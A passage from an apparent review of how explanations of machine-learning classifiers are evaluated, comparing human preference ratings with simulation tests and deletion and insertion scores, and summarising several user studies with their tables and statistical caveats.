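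Scoring an explanation by its similarity to human-written ones does not show that it is accurate either. *CAuSE* (2025), which generates text explanations for classifiers that combine images and text, warns that a faithful explanation can score lower when the classifier reasons differently from people. In one of its examples, the explanation closer to the human one left out the classifier's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness because an explanation should also work for wrong predictions, and human labels reflect what the model ought to do.

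### Showing participants how the classifier behaves

Researchers can avoid step 1 by also showing participants evidence about the classifier. In the thought experiment, they could add an image of a long-billed bird on land. The water classifier scores it 0.05 and the bill classifier scores it 0.95, so participants could tell from the score which explanation is right.

Checking a claim about a model takes much less knowledge than understanding the model. Someone who would never have guessed that a classifier responds to water can confirm it by comparing its scores for the same bird with and without water. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people who understood the model would not need an explanation is therefore too strong.

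Participants may need only one or two altered copies of the photograph to check a sample-level explanation, provided that the edit changes only the highlighted part. Even then, the check is rough. They could see that the water affects the classification, but few could say whether its attribution should be 0.3 or 0.4.

A class-level claim also covers inputs that aren't shown. A few counterexamples can refute the explanation "long bill", but a panel of photographs consistent with it supports it only for the kinds of photograph in the panel. If all the long-billed birds in the panel are on water and all the short-billed birds are on land, the panel can't distinguish a classifier that uses bill length from one that uses the background, no matter how many photographs it contains.

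Part of the *DEXTER* user study partly tested accuracy by having participants compare a generated picture with evidence from the classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues showed them the picture along with a real photograph, in which the region where a feature inside the classifier responded was marked in red. They asked what the two had in common, such as shape, colour, texture or context. The answers could be no more reliable than the marking.

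If a study shows participants enough evidence to judge whether an explanation is accurate, researchers can usually check the explanation against the classifier's scores directly. The participants' votes then measure how well people read that evidence.

### Telling participants about a planted bias

Another reply is to train a classifier to use a known spurious cue and tell participants about it, so they no longer have to guess what it uses from their knowledge of the class. This requires checking that the classifier learned the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the cue to images from other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the target class. They counted a model as biased if this happened more than 85% of the time and as normal if it happened less than 10%.

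Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew about possible spurious cues. The explanations were heat-maps, lists of influential training images, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the researchers have defined.

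| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Biased model, not told | Normal model, told | Biased model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The figures are median ratings. Only participants who knew about the cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the biased model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other methods were ineffective, but this slightly understates the effect of heat-maps. People who saw heat-maps gave the biased model a median rating one point lower than the normal model, whether or not they knew about the cues. Still, a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop anyone from using the model.

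TCAV produces a class-level explanation, while each heat-map explains one prediction. TCAV had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had already defined the spurious cue as one of its concepts. An auditor who hasn't thought of the cue can't use TCAV to test for it.

Heat-maps could also highlight a cue that the model didn't use. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar heat-maps were to an ideal map that highlighted only the planted cue, with scores above 0.75 indicating high similarity. When the cue was a small tag in dog pictures, gradient maps of the biased model scored 0.71. Maps of the normal model, which didn't use the tag, scored 0.76 on pictures that contained it. A participant who knew about the tag and looked for it would have found it highlighted for both models, and might have approved of a false explanation of the normal one.

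Telling participants about a planted cue helps them judge class-level explanations better than sample-level ones. If the classifier has learned to predict "horse" from a watermark, an explanation of the class that leaves out the watermark is incomplete. But the same classifier may have recognised one particular horse by its shape, even in a picture with a watermark, so knowing about the bias isn't enough to tell participants what caused that prediction.

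### Asking experts

Experts notice mistakes that other people miss. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor sees that its reasoning is flawed. They recommend that researchers take expertise into account when they measure plausibility.

A doctor's expertise is about the disease, not the classifier. Similarly, an ornithologist knows that water doesn't make a bird a waterbird, so they might reject the explanation "the classifier responds to water" more firmly than a layperson would. People who build classifiers are better placed to judge such an explanation because they know that models often rely on backgrounds. They may suspect water before seeing any evidence, but a suspicion based on classifiers in general doesn't show what this one does.

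An ornithologist's knowledge of birds is more useful once someone has established which cue the classifier uses. At the class level, the ornithologist can say whether the cue is a legitimate sign of a waterbird or a spurious one. At the sample level, they can say whether the highlighted patch is a bill.

### Preference as evidence of clarity

Some researchers who run preference studies don't claim to measure accuracy. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the faithfulness of MorphoSHAP with automated measures and presented their user study as evidence of how well people could interpret the results. It makes sense to test faithfulness and interpretability separately, but they also asked participants which heat-map was most accurate.

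Preference directly shows what people like and, if the question is specific enough, what they find clear. Clarity matters because an explanation that nobody understands is of little use, however accurate. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate dimensions of quality. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to give more weight to whether people can act on an explanation, but they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. For example, a rejected loan applicant given a clear but false reason may spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

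Preference is therefore most useful for choosing between explanations with the same content. If a heat-map and a sentence both correctly show that the lake raised the score of one photograph, researchers can reasonably use the one that people find clearer. The same applies to a list of words and a paragraph that give the same information about a class. Relying on preference is riskier at the class level, where a simpler description is often clearer because it leaves out exceptions. For example, "water" is clearer than "water, or a long bill when there is no water", but it is wrong about some waterbirds.

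### Training a classifier to give plausible explanations

Explanation-guided learning trains a classifier to produce explanations that match what people consider relevant. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this training also changes what the classifier relies on. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained classifiers to recognise the clothing. They also added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. In the most extreme version, the shortcut matched the correct class in 95% of the training pictures.

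They measured plausibility as the share of a heat-map's total attribution that fell on the clothing:

$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$ and $E$ is the set of pixels that show the clothing. A person would expect a clothing classifier to use the clothing, so the score measures agreement with human expectations even though no one voted on these heat-maps. A map with 80% of its attribution on the clothing scores 0.8, even if the classifier relies entirely on the patch.

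They measured robustness by testing accuracy on pictures in which the shortcut no longer indicated the class. They measured fidelity, their term for faithfulness, by replacing pixels in order of attribution. If a map is faithful, replacing the highest-ranked pixels first should change the prediction quickly, while replacing the lowest-ranked first should leave it unchanged for longer.

Some of the training methods penalised heat-maps that highlighted anything except the clothing. They raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Other methods changed the training pictures, for example by adding copies with everything except the clothing blanked out. These raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in plausibility.

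Fidelity did not track either of the other two measures. When the background was the shortcut and matched the class 95% of the time, training on clothing alone made the classifier more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods that Dembinsky and colleagues tried. When a patch was an equally strong shortcut, a combination of training methods improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. The researchers suggest that training had shifted the heat-maps towards the clothing more than it had shifted the classifier's behaviour. Before this training, the heat-maps could be highly faithful because they highlighted the patch.

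They relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Researchers who repeatedly adjust an explanation method to win more votes could run into the same problem. The experiment used artificial pictures, and its fidelity scores depend on how the researchers replaced the pixels, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary photographs. But a few cases are enough to show that higher plausibility can't substitute for the other measures.

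### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and these often sound convincing. People risk accepting an answer because they like the explanation.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used 100 common-sense questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. A language model wrote arguments for and against each answer, and participants rated how likely the answer was from 1 to 5. Across two sets of questions, supporting arguments raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45 points. The same kind of argument lowered the rating of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points, perhaps because people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. The gap between correct and wrong answers shrank by over 40% in both sets, although people still rated the correct answers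 higher.

Palta and colleagues used a small preference study to choose the most persuasive model to write the arguments. Four people compared arguments from four models and picked the best and most believable.

In this work, the model argued for answers it had been assigned. The work therefore doesn't quite show that people find models' explanations of their own predictions persuasive even when the predictions are wrong, although Herrewijnen and colleagues cite it as evidence of that. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closer. Its participants, who had a high-school education, saw difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had about 25 people. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering. Others saw a summary of the trace,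 or an explanation that a different model had written afterwards.

| Explanation | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

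Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people more willing to accept answers, correct or not. Their evidence is weak for incorrect answers. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of these by only about four percentage points, which could easily be chance, and traces didn't raise it at all. Two-sided arguments lowered acceptance by a larger amount, but that result is also uncertain in groups of this size.

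People rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterward. They rated the text that the answering model had produced least helpful. That text may not be a faithful account either, but the other model could not report how the answering model had worked.

Making an explanation more appealing can make it less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models to explain their decisions by editing the input so that the decision would change. Prompts that guided the edits with a rationale produced smaller edits that better matched the evidence people considered relevant, but these edits were less faithful, meaning they changed the model's own decision less often. Larger models did better on both faithfulness and agreement with people, so the two don't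 always conflict.

Persuasive explanations can still contain real information about a model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This test compared predictions with the model's actual behaviour, so the result didn't depend on whether anyone found the explanations convincing.

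## What happens when preferences are compared with understanding

Researchers can ask people to predict what the classifier will do instead of asking which explanation they like. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this task. In forward simulation, a person uses explanations to predict the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, its output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. Each prediction is right or wrong regardless of what the person thinks of the explanation, so a study that also collects ratings can check whether the explanations people like are the ones that help them predict the output.

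A sample-level explanation should help people predict the classifier's output for an altered copy of the input it explains. To predict the label of an unrelated input, people need to know how the classifier treats the class. Without a class-level explanation, they have to work that out from examples.

### Ruling out other ways to pass

People can do well on a simulation test without learning anything from the explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent this:

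- An explanation can give the answer away. LIME's explanations, for example, include a predicted score. In the forward test, participants therefore made predictions for different inputs from the ones explained.
- People can learn from examples alone, so each participant first made predictions without any explanations.
- Most classifiers are usually right, so guessing the true label works well. One of the two classifiers in the study was 83% accurate. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so that always guessing the true label would succeed only half the time.
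- Some explanations cover only a few inputs, and look better than they are if people can skip the rest. Participants had to answer every question.

One classifier labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

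In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, participants saw up to 32 inputs with the classifier's predictions and predicted its output for an altered copy of each. They did this first without explanations and then with them. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for half of the altered copies.

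Hase and Bansal compared LIME and anchors with three other methods. "Decision boundary" shows a series of edits to the input that ends in a different label. "Prototype" is a classifier that labels an input by its similarity to stored cases and shows the closest one, so it explains its own predictions rather than those of an existing black box. "Composite" combines the other four methods.

The study collected 2,166 responses from 39 tests, or about four tests for each combination of method and dataset. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once participants had explanations. The first two columns of changes and the next two split the same responses in different ways.

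| Method | Reviews | Income table | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests | Mean rating, reviews | Mean rating, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | **11.25** | 5.70 | 5.25 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchors | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | **9.53** | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

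Only the two changes in bold were significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain on the income table is about 2 to 20 points. With 20 comparisons, one false positive would be likely even if no explanation helped. Under Holm's correction, LIME's p-value would rise from 0.014 to 0.28 and neither result would be significant. Hase and Bansal acknowledge the wide intervals and advise caution.

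Another weakness is that participants always worked without explanations first, so they could have improved through practice, as Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. But practice should have helped with all five methods, and most showed little improvement.

### Whether ratings predicted usefulness

Hase and Bansal's participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. LIME and the composite method got the highest ratings on both datasets. On the income table, LIME's ratings agreed with performance, but the composite method came second in the ratings and raised accuracy by only 0.33 points.

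Across the five methods, the rank correlation between ratings and gains was 0.4 for the reviews and 0.3 for the income table. These figures are very weak evidence either way, because with five methods only a perfect match between the two orders would be significant at the 5% level.

Hase and Bansal had more data on individual answers. In the counterfactual test, participants rated an explanation and then used it to make a prediction. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for the reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for the income table. They found no evidence that ratings predicted correct answers, but note that this does not rule out a relationship. Both ranges include a gain of 5 points per step, which would add up to about 30 points across the scale and make ratings very informative.

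One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The original sentence began "A bittersweet film", and the classifier labeled it positive. The altered copy began "A teary film", with two other words changed, and the classifier labeled it negative. The anchor for the original was the word "bittersweet", which the altered copy no longer contained, so the anchor didn't apply to it. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after participants had seen explanations.

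### Learning from heat-maps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether heat-maps of some photographs help people predict a classifier's output for others. For each of 14 photographs, 64 participants with technical backgrounds predicted whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse. They had 12 similar photographs to learn from, including some the classifier had got wrong. Half of the participants also saw heat-maps of those 12.

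The heat-map method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the score back through the network to the pixels. The researchers had chosen it partly because most participants in their pilot studies preferred its heat maps, which trace the outlines of objects, to LIME's patches.

Participants who saw heat-maps predicted the output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The heat-maps did not change how confident participants were in their predictions.

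People were especially bad at predicting the classifier's mistakes. They predicted its output correctly for 79.4% of the photographs in which it had rightly found the animal, but for only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of the animals it had missed. They expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, although it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these kinds of outcome.

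The heat-maps had a much larger effect on what people said about the classifier. When participants with heat-maps were asked what it responded to, 83.9% of the features they mentioned were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or an animal's outline. The figure was 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that the maps helped people learn about features the classifier uses. But these percentages measure whether a map could highlight a feature, not whether the classifier relied on it. The maps may also have drawn attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which have no particular location in a picture.

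Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend supplementing explanations of single inputs with class-level ones, such as a measure of how sensitive the "cat" prediction is to noses in general. A heat-map might show that a cat's nose mattered in one photograph, but viewers still can't tell how much the score would change in another photograph without a visible nose.

### Which tasks heat-maps help with

Colin and colleagues tested heat-maps with 1,150 participants across three tasks. The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and the second separated two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Each participant saw explanations from only one method, which avoided the order problem in the earlier study. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new photographs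 without explanations. They did this three times and could look back at the examples.

Let $h_K(x)$ be the prediction of someone who has studied $K$ explained examples, and $h_0(x)$ the prediction of someone who has studied the same examples without explanations. The usefulness of an explanation method is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\Pr\big(h_K(x) = \hat{y}(x)\big)}{\Pr\big(h_0(x) = \hat{y}(x)\big)}$$

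A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The table combines the three rounds, with significant improvements in bold.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
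| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the biased classifier. In the final round, people who had seen its maps predicted the output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. Occlusion also helped on this task, and it is the only one of the six methods that needs just the classifier's scores. The last row is a control map that highlights eye-catching parts of the picture and ignores the classifier. It tests whether any map would help by making people pay more attention, and it didn't help.

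None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heat-map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the maps for both species highlight the ears, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to their size, shape or colour. In support of this, they found heat-maps less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A class-level descriptor such as "large, pointed ears" could supply the missing information, but the study didn't test descriptors.

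The study didn't collect preference ratings for the maps, so it can't show whether ratings would have identified the useful ones. It did compare usefulness with a common automatic measure of faithfulness, which records how quickly the classifier's score falls as the most important pixels are removed. Methods that did better on this measure were not more useful to people, and some were less useful.

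### How many concepts people can use

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of whole classes. Each explanation was a list of concepts with weights. In the list for "bedroom", for example, a bed added 4.2 to the score and a coffee table subtracted 1.5. The study divided 125 participants into four groups. In three groups, people ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and a program used the ticks to compute a score for each of four classes. The fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead.

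| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Classifier's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People took longer and missed more concepts as the list grew, but prediction accuracy hardly changed. The 4.8-point gap between 8 concepts and example photographs could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 7 points with about 31 people per group.

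The prediction figures for concepts are also a weak measure of understanding. Each prediction was the class with the highest computed score, so the figures mainly measure how well people spotted objects. Someone could tick every box correctly without learning how the classifier handles bedrooms.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then showed participants how often explanations of each length matched the classifier, and asked how many concepts they would want. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, with 16 the most popular, and only 6% chose 64. This is a better preference question than most because participants could see what they would lose by choosing a simpler explanation. Their preference for short lists also fits the finding that they recognised concepts more reliably on shorter lists. But the researchers' upper limit of 32 concepts rests mainly on preference, because the study didn't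 test how well people could use longer lists.

### Favourites that help little more

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found a clearer difference between what people liked and what helped them. Their 127 participants predicted whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. After each of 40 practice questions, one group saw a counterfactual, such as "John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units rather than 5". A second group saw a cause ("because he drank 5 units"), and a third saw only the result. Everyone then answered 40 more questions without feedback or explanations.

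| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group that saw only the result, with no explanation, but not significantly better than the group that saw causes. It was, however, much more satisfied and trusting than the group that saw causes, which gave the lowest ratings of all despite predicting slightly better than the group with no explanation. The counterfactual group therefore ranked first in both ratings and predictions, but its lead was exaggerated in the ratings, and the other two groups were in reverse order. Those two groups did not differ significantly in either ratings or predictions, so the reversal may be chance.

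Böck and colleagues found that people rated LIME above Integrated Gradients for explaining a hate-speech classifier. They also asked participants to predict the classifier's output for five sentences, first from the text alone and then with explanations from each of three methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients and GlobEnc, which is based on attention. Explanations improved accuracy by at least 12.9 percentage points. Accuracy was highest with Integrated Gradients, 2.9 points above LIME and GlobEnc.

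The paper reports no significance test for this gap. With five sentences per participant, 2.9 points is one extra correct answer for every seven participants. This does not establish that people preferred the less useful method. LIME also did best when the researchers removed the most important words and measured the change in the classifier's output, so the ratings agreed with one of the two other tests.

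Because the classifier had labelled all five sentences correctly, participants could succeed at the task by judging the sentences themselves, without understanding the classifier. They also saw the same sentences in every round, and the round without explanations always came first, so some of the 12.9-point improvement could come from practice. The coloured words may also have revealed the answer.

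Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in this study. Participants were least accurate without an explanation and most accurate with Integrated Gradients, but their average confidence was highest without an explanation (3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5) and lowest with Integrated Gradients (2.7).

### A test that rewards plausible explanations

An objective score can measure plausibility too. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot helps people understand heat-maps. Sixty participants saw explanations from three image classifiers that had made the same predictions, and chose the classifier they thought would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers' real accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%.

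Zhang and colleagues picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanation maps. They considered a map reasonable if it highlighted distinctive features of the class and avoided irrelevant ones. Participants could therefore get the right answer by choosing the map that best fitted their own idea of the object. The researchers say they wanted to test whether people could read the maps, not whether the maps were faithful. But their selection would have excluded any image where the most accurate classifier relied on the background and its map showed this. A fairer test would include some images where the more accurate classifier has the less reasonable map.

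They rejected tests in which people classify the images themselves, because people can do that without help. Asking participants to predict the classifier's output, including its mistakes, would have avoided this problem.

The table shows results from 15 people per method before any conversation and from five people per method after a conversation with the researchers' chatbot. Participants rated usefulness from 1 to 7.

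| Method | Right choice, before | Usefulness, before | Right choice, after | Usefulness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% | 5.3 | 52% | 5.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 5.2 | 92% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21% | 4.7 | 44% | 5.2 |
| SHAP | 47% | 5.3 | 80% | 6.1 |

Ratings and performance both rose after the conversation, but this is weak evidence that ratings track understanding, because people could score well on the test by choosing reasonable-looking maps. Before the conversation, people rated LIME slightly more useful than Grad-CAM, although they chose correctly less than half as often with LIME. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so LIME's maps barely helped them.

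After the conversation, only five people made choices for each method, 25 in total, so SHAP's score of 80% means 20 correct choices. The main analysis pools the methods, which gives 20 people in each group. It supports the claim that the chatbot helped, but the samples for each method are too small for detailed comparisons between them.

### How often the favourite was the most useful

| Study | Highest rated | Best for performance |
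|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, income table | LIME | LIME |
| Hase and Bansal, film reviews | LIME | Composite |
| Warren and colleagues | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |
| Böck and colleagues | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
| Zhang and colleagues, before the conversation | SHAP | Grad-CAM |

The explanation people liked most was also the most useful in two of the five comparisons. Most of the studies were too small to establish which explanation was best, so some of these matches and mismatches are probably due to chance. On the film reviews, for example, the composite method beat the prototype method by only 0.12 points, and neither had a significant effect.

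Suppose one explanation improves predictions by 5 percentage points more than another. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so researchers would need about 76 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study had 32. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, where each person saw only ten photographs, the standard deviation was about 24 points. Researchers would need about 360 people per group for the same chance, and the study had 31.

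A small study can miss a link between ratings and performance, or show one by chance when none exists. If a study compares only two explanations, the favourite has a 50% chance of being the more useful one even if ratings contain no information about usefulness.

### Ratings of explanations that are all true

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people each rate 12 counterfactuals from a set of 85. The counterfactuals explained classifiers that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was and whether a patient had heart disease. Participants rated the accuracy of the model's prediction and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

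A single underlying factor accounted for 74.1% of the variation in the five ratings. People seem to have formed one overall impression and repeated it, even when asked about accuracy and satisfaction separately.

Every counterfactual in the study was true in the sense that it changed the classifier's prediction, so differences in the ratings reflect something other than whether the counterfactuals were true.

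Liedeker and colleagues compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, such as how many features had changed and how close the altered input was to real data. Only one, the "trust score", correlated significantly with the combined rating across all 85 explanations. It measures how much closer the altered input is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings.

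The correlations with ratings differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several measures of the size of the change had negative correlations, as strong as −0.64. For obesity, measures of variety and completeness had positive correlations of up to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. The researchers also tried all 127 combinations of measures with five kinds of statistical model, but combining measures barely helped. On average, four of the kinds predicted new ratings worse than guessing the mean, and the fifth often failed to reach a solution.

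The signs of these correlations are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say whether the rating scale was reversed before the analysis. Participants answered from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number was a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for smaller changes, which is correct only if they reversed the scale. If they didn't, people preferred larger changes.

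With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so it may have missed weaker ones. It also didn't test what participants could do with the explanations. The results show that ratings and automatic measures disagree, but not which better indicates understanding.

### Ratings when explanations are partly wrong

In most of these studies, nobody knew exactly how accurate the explanations were. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled accuracy by generating line graphs and a simulated AI that sorted them into two classes by one region of the graph. A heat-map overlapped that region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The graphs had no everyday meaning, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

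Each of 200 participants saw heat-maps at one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's decision for 20 graphs with feedback and then for 20 more without it. Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A small improvement in an explanation's correctness may therefore make no noticeable difference to its readers.

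Even with perfect heat-maps, only some participants predicted well above chance, which the averages don't show. Less accurate heat-maps reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so a good score on a simulation test doesn't prove that someone knows the pattern.

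Participants' own ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct heat-maps. If this finding holds up, ratings can help show who has understood an accurate explanation, but are uninformative when the explanation is partly wrong. Researchers would then have to establish that an explanation is accurate before they could learn much from its ratings. Baer and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. With about 50 people in each group, a correlation below roughly 0.28 would not have been significant, so the study may have been too small to detect a weaker correlation in the other groups.

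## Testing an explanation against the classifier itself

Researchers can test an explanation without relying on people's opinions of it, by changing the photographs and running the classifier again. If a lake raised one photograph's "waterbird" score, removing the lake should lower that score. If the classifier generally responds to water when it predicts "waterbird", removing the water should lower the scores of many photographs.

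### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two scores for heat-maps that don't depend on human judgement.

The deletion test removes pixels from the picture in batches, starting with those the map ranks highest, and runs the classifier after each batch. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order. If $x_{-k}$ is the picture after $k$ removals, $x_{+k}$ is the blurred copy after $k$ restorations and $K$ is the number of batches, then

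$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_c(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_c(x_{+k})$$

Each is roughly the area under a curve of the score. A good map should have low deletion and high insertion. For the toy photograph with both water and a long bill, treating each feature as one batch gives:

| Order of importance | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Water, then bill | 0.325 | 0.945 |
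| Bill, then water | 0.475 | 0.795 |

The map that ranks the water first does better on both tests. But the tests use only the order of the attributions, so values of 0.62 and 0.32 get the same result as 0.99 and 0.01.

### Pictures the classifier has never seen

A half-erased photograph looks strange, and the classifier may react to the erasing itself. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that restoring an oval region on a plain background could make a classifier label it a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred picture. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

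The paper that proposed RISE reports a deletion score of 0.108 for it on ResNet50, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. The deletion test may favour RISE because the test blacks out pixels, and RISE makes its maps in a similar way, by darkening random parts of the picture and recording the classifier's scores.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored over 15 methods on more than 2,000 images and found that the deletion ranking varied widely with the choice of replacement. They also proved that the best method depends on the replacement even for linear models. Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients are among the best if the test sets features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best if it adds uniform noise. For example, if the score is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(0.1, 0.9)$, setting the first feature to zero lowers the score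 by 0.3 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.9, so the second seems more important. But if each feature is shifted by the same amount, the first seems more important because shifting it changes the score three times as much.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider this reassuring, because 80% of the insertion score came from highly unnatural pictures. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the picture natural. With most of them, the classifier still predicted some class with high confidence when none of the original picture remained. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly reports high confidence on plain black inputs.

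*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several remedies. One is to retrain the classifier on pictures with the important parts removed. This makes such pictures familiar, but it also produces a different classifier. If we retrained the toy classifier without any water, it might learn to rely on the bill, and water would look unimportant even though the original classifier used it heavily. Another remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible content, but the shape of a gap can still reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole would. A useful control is to remove the same amount of the picture at random and measure how much further the score falls when the highlighted parts are removed instead.

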